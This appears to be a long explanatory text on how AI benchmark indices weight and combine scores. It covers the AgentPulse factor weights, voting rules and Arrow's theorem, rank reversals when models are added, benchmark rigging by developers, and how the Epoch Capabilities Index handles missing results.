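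The CRITIC method gives more weight to components that vary a lot and correlate little with the others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Benchmark Health Index* to rank 158 AI benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely the developers of capable models report them. The resulting weights were 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%, close to equal thirds. Zhu and colleagues found that the CRITIC ranking was more stable than an equally weighted one when they added noise or removed models. That is some evidence for the method, though a stable ranking can still give the wrong components too much weight.

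Applying both methods to the correlations between AgentPulse's four factors shows how much they can disagree. With the factors standardised, the rounded weights are:

| | Benchmarks | Adoption | Sentiment | Ecosystem health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 35% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Principal components | 24% | 31% | 6% | 39% |
| CRITIC | 24% | 27% | 29% | 19% |

Principal components analysis gives ecosystem health the largest weight because it correlates with adoption at 0.61, while CRITIC gives it the smallest. CRITIC favours sentiment because sentiment correlates weakly with the other signals, but random numbers would also correlate weakly with them. Both methods are objective in the sense that anyone who runs them gets the same answer, but choosing between them requires a judgement about whether agreement between signals is a good thing.

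Regression finds the weights with which the signals best predict an outcome, such as revenue or the number of paying users. These weights have a meaning that others can test, somewhat as prices give meaning to the weights in GDP. A good outcome measure is hard to find, however. If the makers had one for every system, they could rank by it, so regression is most useful when they have it for some systems and want to estimate it for the rest. Correlated signals and small samples also make the weights unstable, and some may come out negative. Sentiment and adoption correlate at −0.29 in AgentPulse, so a regression on paying users might well give sentiment a negative weight, and better sentiment would then lower an agent's rank. The fitted weights also need testing on systems that the regression did not use.

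The last method, known as benefit of the doubt, gives each system the weights most favourable to it. These are the non-negative weights that make its score as high as possible, on the condition that no system would score above 1 with the same weights. A developer whose system ranks low therefore can't blame the weights, and systems can score well for different strengths. But because the weights can differ between systems, the scores aren't directly comparable, and many systems tie for first.

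The method can be applied to the published benchmark, adoption and sentiment factors of the five agents compared earlier. Claude Code scores 1 with all its weight on benchmarks, Cline with all of it on adoption, and OpenHands with all of it on sentiment. Codex is last of the five on the composite, but it scores about 0.98 when adoption, where it has a zero, gets no weight. The method can show whether any reasonable set of priorities would put a system near the top, but it separates the systems too little to rank them well.

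Expert weights seem the most defensible choice for an index that combines different kinds of evidence, provided the experts know what they are being asked. People who distribute 100 points among the components usually think they are rating each component's importance, but in a weighted sum the points determine how large a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another.

### Measuring influence

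Paruolo and colleagues propose measuring how much each component actually affects the scores. Their measure is the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. Write y for the index and x_i for component i:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

The numerator is the variance of E[y | x_i], the average index score among systems with a given value of x_i. If that average changes a lot as x_i changes, the variance is large and the component has a lot of influence. S_i runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if x_i were fixed.

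Few systems share the same value of x_i, so the researchers fit a smooth curve to a plot of y against x_i. If the relationship is linear, S_i is the square of the ordinary correlation between the component and the index.

In the paper's example, a dean gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are independent but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an influence of 7/9, or 0.78. (The paper gives 0.016 for each of the other two, but its own formula gives 1/9, or 0.11.) Standardising the three scores makes their influence equal. But if teaching and administration then correlate at 0.7, they have an influence of 0.66 each and publications only 0.23, although all three have the same weight and variance. Teaching and administration have more influence because they are correlated with each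 other, while publications are independent of both.

Even when components are independent and have equal spread, their influence is proportional to the square of their weight rather than the weight itself. AgentPulse's weights of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% would then give shares of influence of 46%, 24%, 15% and 15%. With the published correlations between its factors, still assuming equal spread, S is about 0.66 for ecosystem health, 0.59 for benchmarks, 0.27 for adoption and 0.16 for sentiment. These values add up to more than 1 because correlated components share credit for the same variance. Ecosystem health would have more influence than benchmarks despite having little more than half the weight. The real spreads are surely not equal, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the correlations.

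Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six well-known indices. The mismatch in the last column is the largest difference between a component's relative weight and its relative influence, both expressed as ratios to those of the component with the largest weight, so 0 means a perfect match.

| Index | Stated weights | Influence (S) | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% for each of six indicators | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
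| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Teacher–student ratio 20%, survey of employers 10% | 0.21 and 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy 33%, school enrolment 11% | 0.80 and 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three equal parts | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Five equal parts | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Use of resources 29%, "sustainable world" 29% | 0.64 and 0.06 | 0.91 |

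In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but the same influence. All four of the index's indicators were strongly correlated, so countries came out in much the same order whichever one got the most weight. The researchers call such weights "little more than cosmetic". By contrast, some parts of the Sustainable Society Index were negatively correlated, so a country's high score on one tended to be cancelled by a low score on another.

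The mismatch figure is somewhat unfair to indices with unequal weights. When two components are independent and standardised, their influence is proportional to the square of their weights, so weights of 2 to 1 produce influences of 4 to 1 and a mismatch of 0.25. Squaring cannot explain the mismatches in the Shanghai ranking or the 2009 Human Development Index, because it makes influence more unequal than the weights, and in both indices influence was more equal.

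Adjusting the weights often cannot give each component the influence that the index's makers intended. Suppose two standardised benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the makers want the first to have twice the influence of the second. Even if they give the first 100% of the weight, the second still has an influence of 0.9² = 0.81, because it correlates with the first. With non-negative weights, the ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23. To reach 2, the makers would need weights of about 213% and −113%, and a model would lose points for improving on the second benchmark.

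For any number of components, and assuming straight-line relationships, Paruolo and colleagues derive the only weights that produce the intended influences:

w = Σ⁻¹g / (1′Σ⁻¹g)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the components. Each entry of g is the square root of a component's intended relative influence, multiplied by that component's standard deviation divided by the first component's. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Because there is only one solution, if it contains a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights can produce the intended influences.

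This happened in four of the five indices they tested, including the Index of African Governance, whose makers only wanted five equal parts. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where two parts meant to be equally important would have needed weights of 16% and 41%. The researchers left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies its parts and was already well balanced.

AgentPulse appears to have the same problem. If its stated weights express how much influence each factor should have, the formula gives weights of about 32% for benchmarks, 56% for adoption, 39% for sentiment and −27% for ecosystem health. The last weight is negative because ecosystem health already gets so much influence through its correlations with adoption and benchmarks. These figures again assume that the factors have equal spread, and correlations from 50 agents are imprecise.

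Paruolo and colleagues suggest several remedies, the easiest of which is to publish each component's influence next to its weight. They also suggest keeping components separate when they conflict strongly, or choosing the weights that minimize the mismatch between intended and actual influence. Those weights would have to change whenever new systems changed the correlations, so they are a poor fit for a field with new models every month.

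### The AgentPulse ablation

Gao and colleagues ran an ablation to see what difference each factor made, using the 11 agents with published scores on SWE-bench Verified. They removed one factor at a time, shared its weight among the others in proportion, and calculated the rank correlation between the new composite and the SWE-bench scores.

| Version of the index | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
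|---|---|
| All four factors | 0.03 |
| Without benchmarks | −0.33 |
| Without adoption | 0.57 |
| Without sentiment | 0.42 |
| Without ecosystem health | 0.10 |
| Benchmarks alone | 0.95 |

The benchmark factor alone has a correlation below 1 with SWE-bench because it also includes other tests. With all four factors, an agent's rank on the composite barely predicts its rank on SWE-bench, even though benchmarks have the largest weight.

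The covariance between the composite and the benchmark factor shows how this can happen. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls:

Cov(AP, B) = 0.35 Var(B) + 0.25 Cov(A, B) + 0.20 Cov(S, B) + 0.20 Cov(E, B)

The first term is always positive, but the other three can cancel it. Four of the 11 agents (Claude Code, Cline, OpenHands and Codex) have published values for three factors, and the fourth can be calculated by subtraction. Across these four agents, the benchmark term is 44 ten-thousandths. Adoption contributes −33, sentiment −11 and ecosystem health −13, which leaves a total slightly below zero. Adoption lowers the total most because it varies nearly twice as much as benchmark scores do (a standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.11) and tends to be low where they are high.

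Codex's better benchmark results give it a 0.081 advantage over Cline in the composite score. Cline has larger advantages in adoption (0.138) and ecosystem health (0.070 more), so it ranks well ahead overall.

Without the benchmark weight, the correlation would be −0.33, so the weight moves the order considerably closer to that of SWE-bench. The other factors move it just as far in the opposite direction. A component can therefore have a large effect on the calculation even when the final order barely reflects it.

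Gao and colleagues argue that these 11 agents are unrepresentative, because they include strong closed products that score zero for adoption. Across all 50 agents, the correlation between benchmarks and adoption is slightly positive, at 0.05. The point is fair, but the 0.05 is weak evidence because untested agents get a default score of 0.5. With only 11 agents, a correlation of 0.03 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, so we can conclude little from the ablation about agents in general. It does accurately describe how the formula ranked these 11, the only agents on the list whose SWE-bench scores a buyer could check.

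They also accept that a benchmark weight of 35% may be too low for users who care mainly about capability. Small changes in weight barely affect the ranking, so these users would do better to drop adoption altogether than to add a few points to the benchmark weight.

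## Averages, rank-based rules and dependence on which models are listed

A weighted sum always lets a gain on one component make up for a loss on another. Some rules limit this, and others use only each system's rank on each component. Switching rules can change the ranking even when the data and the stated weights stay the same.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

For two equally weighted components x and y, the arithmetic mean is (x + y) / 2 and the geometric mean is √(xy). A system that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has the same arithmetic mean, 0.5, as one that scores 0.5 on both. Its geometric mean is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other system, because a low score pulls the product down.

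With unequal weights, each component is raised to the power of its weight. AgentPulse's formula would become

B^0.35 × A^0.25 × S^0.20 × E^0.20

This would put Cline (about 0.582) ahead of Claude Code (about 0.575), reversing the published order. Cline's four factors lie between about 0.54 and 0.70, while Claude Code's range from 0.37 to 0.82.

Under a geometric mean, OpenAI Codex would score 0 despite its benchmark factor of 0.796, because its adoption factor is 0. The index's makers could replace the zero with a small number, but that number would largely determine the score. Codex would get about 0.21 with a floor of 0.01 and about 0.12 with a floor of 0.001. In the weighted sum, lowering the floor by the same amount would change its score by about 0.002. A geometric mean is therefore safe only when a zero means none of the quantity is present, and Codex obviously has users despite its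 adoption factor of 0.

The geometric mean has one advantage over a sum, which is that rescaling a factor doesn't change the ranking. Halving every system's adoption factor would multiply all the scores by the same number. In a sum, it would have the same effect as halving adoption's weight, which could change the ranking.

### Mean win rate and pairwise majority

Averaging is harder to justify when the components have different units. HELM, Stanford's family of leaderboards for language models, used different metrics for translation and multiple-choice questions, so *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) ranked models by mean win rate instead. A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models that it beats, and the leaderboard averages these shares over all tasks.

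When no models tie, mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. With n models, the Borda count gives the best model on each task n − 1 points, the next n − 2, and the last none. A model's points on a task equal the number of other models it beats, so dividing them by n − 1 gives its win rate on that task.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks higher whichever wins on more tasks. An index can include weights by giving some components more votes. AgentPulse's weights correspond to 7, 5, 4 and 4 votes. Cline beats Codex by 0.585 to 0.464 on the composite, but it would lose this vote by 9 to 11, because Codex is ahead on benchmarks and slightly ahead on sentiment. Cline's very large lead on adoption counts for five votes, the same as a tiny lead would.

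Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks that exposes a weakness in mean win rate. Each row lists the models from best to worst:

| Number of tasks | Three models | After adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with 10 Borda points each, and C has 7. With D included, B has 19, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. The paper's win rate for A corresponds to 17 points, an error that doesn't affect the order. B moves ahead of A because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six, even though the order of A, B and C is unchanged on every task. A developer could in principle exploit this by entering a slightly weaker version of its own model.

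Under pairwise majority, D can't affect the comparison between A and B. But A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. This loop, known as a Condorcet cycle, means pairwise majority gives no consistent ranking of the three models.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such flaw. The theorem covers rules that take only the ranking from each task and turn these into one overall ranking of three or more models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

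- It accepts any possible combination of task rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two, and not on where other models come.
- No single task dictates the overall order regardless of the rest.

Pairwise majority fails the second condition, and mean win rate fails the fourth.

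The theorem doesn't apply to an index that averages numerical scores. If the scales are fixed, the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, and adding D cannot change it. But the makers have to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another, which they wouldn't have to do if they used only rankings. Zhang and Hardt point out that progress on an easy task can then raise the average more than progress on a hard one.

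Normalisation can also reintroduce rank reversal. Suppose model P scores 60 and 50 on two benchmarks, Q scores 50 and 58, and R scores 40 on both. With min-max scaling based on the observed scores, P averages 0.78 and Q 0.75. Adding a model with scores of 0 and 45 triples the range of the first benchmark. P's lead there shrinks from 0.50 to 0.17, and Q moves ahead overall, with an average of 0.92 to P's 0.78. Z-scores can also cause reversals. AgentPulse uses fixed ceilings, so adding a 51st agent could not reorder the other 50.

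### Cycles and reversals in real results

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The results covered 23 models, with several metrics for each, including accuracy, response time and answer length. The paper treated each metric as a voter.

In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. At least one such cycle occurs in 51 of the 57 subjects.

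That number overstates the problem of cycles. The search covered every trio of metrics from a list of six and every trio of models with complete data, up to 35,420 combinations per subject, and one cycle was enough for a subject to be counted. Some of the votes are also close to meaningless. In formal logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on brevity because its answers averaged 1.00 bytes instead of 1.17, and that difference counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 65% to 40% on accuracy. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on a financial language task, where one model was clearly best.

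To test for rank reversals, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. At least one pair of the original 15 swapped places in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In high school world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already listed. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. This worsened Claude's average rank by a third of a place. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, though its own results had not changed.

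Adding a model to the list can lower another model's rank by at most one place per metric, so a single addition can reverse the order of two models only if they were already close. But readers care about the close contests near the top, and an active leaderboard adds many models.

### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's first condition is that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. Real metrics follow patterns, and Gordienko and colleagues tested for three that guarantee a majority ranking without cycles. The first two guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

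1. Single-peaked rankings: the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric has a favourite spot and ranks models lower the further they lie from it on either side.

2. Group-separable rankings: any set of models splits into two groups that no metric mixes, so each metric puts one whole group above the other.

3. Near-consensus: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

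Questions on human aging are an example of the first pattern. GPT-4-1106-Preview is the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 is the fastest and GPT-4-0613 is the briefest. All three metrics fit the pattern when GPT-4-0613 is in the middle of the line. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics, so it wins even though it is neither the most accurate nor the fastest.

At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. A consistent ranking can exist without any of them, and usually did:

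| Comparison | Consistent ranking on HELM MMLU | Consistent ranking if metrics ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 metrics | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 models, 3 metrics | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 models, 3 metrics | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 models, 4 metrics | 58.5% | 0.03% |

The first row is weak evidence of any pattern, since even random rankings of three models seldom form a cycle, but the third row is much stronger evidence. However, four of the six metrics in these tests were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer's wording. Combining three accuracy metrics always gave a consistent ranking, while combining one accuracy metric with time and length did so only 80.8% of the time. An index that mixes capability with adoption is more like the combination of accuracy, time and length.

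When cycles occur, the researchers recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the makers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. The researchers compared seven classification methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time, using 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 40 of the datasets had a consistent ranking, but another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist of fewer than seven methods.

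### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt had earlier argued that a benchmark suite becomes less stable as its tasks become more diverse. They measured diversity by how much the tasks' rankings disagree, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones.

For suites that average scores, they measured stability by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards the guessing level by the same proportion, so the models keep their order within the task but the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changed the overall ranking most.

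GLUE, a suite of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst mix reversed 11% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mix reversed 54%. Across the suites, diversity and instability correlated at 0.96. For eleven suites ranked by win rate, the test instead added weaker models to the top fifth of the list, and the correlation was 0.61. In more than half of these suites, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more.

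The trade-off for averages follows partly from arithmetic. Adding noise to a task has the same effect as cutting its weight, and if all the tasks agree, no set of positive weights can change the order. The worst case is also extreme, since it can cut a task's weight to a hundredth of its original value or less. A milder test kept at least half of the correct answers, so no task's weight could change by more than a factor of two relative to another's. Under that limit, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still swap order.

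On the same scale, the correlations between AgentPulse's factors imply a diversity of about 0.60, compared with an average of 0.75 for four unrelated factors. Choosing factors that agree more would make the ranking more stable, but it would also make the extra factors more redundant.

### How many tasks it takes to change the winner

A developer can also move up a ranking by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks this would take under four rules. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and changes nothing else. For the typical model, the number of tasks needed to reach first place was:

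| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The easiest way to raise an arithmetic mean is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. A model that trails the leader by an average of 0.20 over 57 subjects has to gain 57 × 0.20 = 11.4 points in total to catch up. If it can go from 0.30 to 1.00 on its worst subjects, 17 of them are enough. Mean win rate does not depend on the size of a win, so once the model is first on a task, further gains there do not raise its win rate. Assuming perfect scores therefore exaggerates the weakness of the arithmetic mean, since leaked questions may raise a score only part of the way.

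The typical model is also far from first place, so its developer has less reason to cheat than the developer of a close rival to the leader. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could come first under the arithmetic mean by cheating on five or fewer subjects, including the leader, which needs none. Under mean win rate and pairwise majority, only the leader could. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could do this under the arithmetic mean. Pairwise majority was slightly harder to rig this way than mean win rate, with 0.33% of models able to come first compared with 0.49%.

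Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because they found the exact answer for all 4,507 models with ordinary software. Their figures do not cover the other way to manipulate mean win rate, which is to enter weaker models that the favourite beats more often than its rivals do.

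### Choosing a rule

In 2025, HELM's new Capabilities leaderboard replaced mean win rate with the mean score, because win rates depend on which models are listed and can shift with tiny differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also ranks by mean score. Its highest-scoring open model, a version of Qwen3, has a mean score of 0.786, which will not change when other models are added.

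For an index that adds systems every month, an arithmetic mean on fixed scales is the best default, provided the index's makers can defend the weights. A geometric mean makes sense if one serious weakness should give a system a low overall score and the makers have measured every component. Mean win rate suits a one-off comparison of a fixed list of systems on tasks with incompatible units, especially if test questions may have leaked. Pairwise majority is most useful to a buyer who is choosing among a few systems and can accept a shortlist if there is no clear winner.

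None of these rules deals well with users who want opposite things. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) imagine that 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. Majority voting puts a, b and c on top, which are the three models the minority likes least. They also construct a second population with exactly the same pairwise results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A rule that uses only overall pairwise results cannot distinguish the two populations.

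They propose that at most 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, more than the one-third limit, so f should move up. Their method for finding such rankings requires several comparisons from each user. Its proven guarantee allows the limit to be exceeded by a factor of about 16 or more, so any top three would satisfy it, though the method did better than its guarantee in tests based on Arena data. For an index with only a few known groups of users, publishing a separate ranking for each group would be simpler.

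## Comparing models that were tested on different benchmarks

The combination rules above need a score for every model on every task, but public results are rarely that complete. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. They found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Index makers can avoid the problem by running every benchmark in their index on every model, as Artificial Analysis does, but this is expensive. Otherwise they have to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

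### Averaging only the available scores

Suppose three models have these published results:

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 20% | 57% |
| Q | 80% | 40% | none | 60% |
| R | none | 75% | 33% | 54% |

Averaging each model's available scores puts Q first and R last. But P beats Q on both tests they share, and R beats P on both of theirs, so the order should be R, P, Q. Q leads only because it has no result on the hard test. If it scored 10% there, its average would fall to 43%. AgentPulse's benchmark factor is also an average of available scores.

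The obvious fixes also have problems. Counting a missing score as zero gives R 36% and Q 40%, which penalizes R for missing a test it would probably have done very well on. Using only the medium test gives the right order but discards four of the seven scores, and in a large table there may be no test that every model has taken. Filling each gap with the test's average also gives the right order here, but it gives Q 27% on the hard test, when the stronger model P got only 20%.

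Even a few missing outputs can change models' ranks. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, averages whatever outputs are available. Only 1.15% of the outputs were missing, but 217 of the 232 gaps belonged to two models, and the gaps were concentrated in particular kinds of writing. Rescoring the models on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed changed the ranks of seven. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and each of the seven stayed within its published margin of error.

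### Why scores are missing

How much damage a gap does depends on its cause. A score is missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the model or the test, as when a server fails during a run. It is "missing at random", a confusing name, if the gap depends only on things the analyst can see. Models from 2023 have few results on benchmarks from 2026, for example, but the release dates are public and an analyst can allow for them. A score is missing not at random if the gap depends on the unseen score itself, as when a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement. (A product with no downloadable package has no download count to find, which is a different problem.)

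*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds of gap in tables of individual answers. It treats safety refusals, along with network delays and usage limits, as a source of completely random gaps. That seems wrong for refusals, since a model that refuses dangerous-looking chemistry questions will have its gaps in chemistry. To produce gaps that depend on the score, the simulation deletes wrong answers, which is an extreme version of a developer leaving out poor results.

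In the example above, Q's developer may have skipped the hard test because every model does badly on it. P's results show how hard the test is, so an analyst can estimate what Q would have scored. But the table would look the same if the developer had run the test and withheld the result because Q scored 2% when a model of its ability should score about 10%.

Developers have an obvious motive and ample opportunity for the second kind of omission. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one announcement. Some of this is innocent, because the study includes image and video generators, which need their own tests. Still, a developer that can choose from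 hundreds of benchmarks can usually find some that make its model look good.

Third parties rarely supply the missing results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

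The scores that developers publish may be fairly accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on seven developers' best models and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The developers' figures were 1.1 points higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with few settings to vary, so this result does not contradict the larger disagreements that Reuel and colleagues found. But it suggests that the main bias is in which results developers publish.

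To look for signs of gaming, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a result with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were slightly higher on the first group, by about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about one time in five, so the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against heavy tuning to popular benchmarks, but the comparison is a poor test for selective reporting, because a benchmark went into the first group if any of eight developers had ever published a result on it, even if the other seven had hidden theirs.

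### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with missing scores by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

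Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 140, the exponent for ARC-AGI is

0.21 × (140 − 145.4) = −1.13

and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^1.13) = 24%. (Epoch AI prints 25%, presumably because it used an unrounded slope.) The other values are:

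| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML can distinguish models across a wider range.

The same equation allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Dividing a score by its shortfall from 100% gives the odds of success, so a score of 90% gives odds of 9 and a score of 80% gives odds of 4. If benchmarks have equal slopes, the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every benchmark. In the three-model example, P's odds are 2.25 times Q's on both the easy test (9 versus 4) and the medium test (1.5 versus 0.67). R's odds are twice P's on the medium and hard tests.

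Now suppose that Q's medium result is also missing. Q and R then share no test, but both can be compared with P. R's odds are twice P's, and P's are 2.25 times Q's, so R's should be 4.5 times Q's. The analyst can also predict Q's score on the hard test. P's odds there are 0.25, and dividing by 2.25 gives odds of 0.11 for Q, or a score of 10%.

Real scores don't fit the equation perfectly as the numbers in this example do, and benchmarks also have different slopes. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using every available score. This still requires some overlap in the benchmarks that different models were tested on. If one group of models had been tested only on old benchmarks and the rest only on new ones, there would be no way to compare the two groups from their scores.

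Scores near 0% or 100% are less useful for estimating capability because the curve is flat there. On ARC-AGI, going from 95% to 97% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 63%, so a small error in a score near the top can greatly change the estimate. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but it keeps the other scores of models that qualify. This rule could delay the ranking of a very strong new model until it has results on enough difficult tests.

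The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change its results. Neither would multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale's zero point and the size of its unit.

In November 2026 Álvarez and Barry of Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The published ECI is the average of these values. Its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The two anchor models have no interval, because their scores are fixed by definition. Uncertainty about their capability is included in the other models' intervals.

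The intervals allow for noisy scores and thin data, but not for selective reporting. When Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of the fit to predict held-out scores, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For a rough estimate of the effect of selective reporting, suppose a developer runs ten tests on which its model should get about 50%, and publishes the five best results relative to expectation. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published scores will be about 7 percentage points too high on average. That would add about 1.4 ECI points if the benchmarks had ARC-AGI's slope, and 3.7 if they had WeirdML's.

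Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. To counter this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This is the right remedy and probably helps more than any refinement of the equation, but it works less well for models with few independent results.

The *FAQ* also describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. The objection seems correct, because someone could stretch the top of the ECI scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped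 curve. The choice of scale matters a lot for claims that progress is speeding up, but much less for a ranking, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order.

### Whether one scale is enough

The equation gives each model a single capability value, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at coding and poor at interpreting images. There is a reasonable case for this simplification because different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Some of this agreement comes from including models of very different ages, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. People using an index usually want to choose between models released in the same few months, and the correlations may be lower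 for those models.

Epoch AI also looked for a second dimension in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Its principal components analysis found one general component that accounted for about half of the variance and a second that was borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI had filled gaps in its table by borrowing from the most similar cases, so some of the pattern may come from the borrowed values.

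Zeng and Papailiopoulos found stronger evidence for a second dimension in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. When they hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the best predictions. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores.

A hidden second dimension does more harm when scores are missing. If every model takes the same tests, their scores on a single scale at least reflect the same mix of skills. If some results are missing, a model's ECI depends on which skills its published tests measure. Two models with identical strengths could get different scores because one developer published mostly coding results and the other published a full set.

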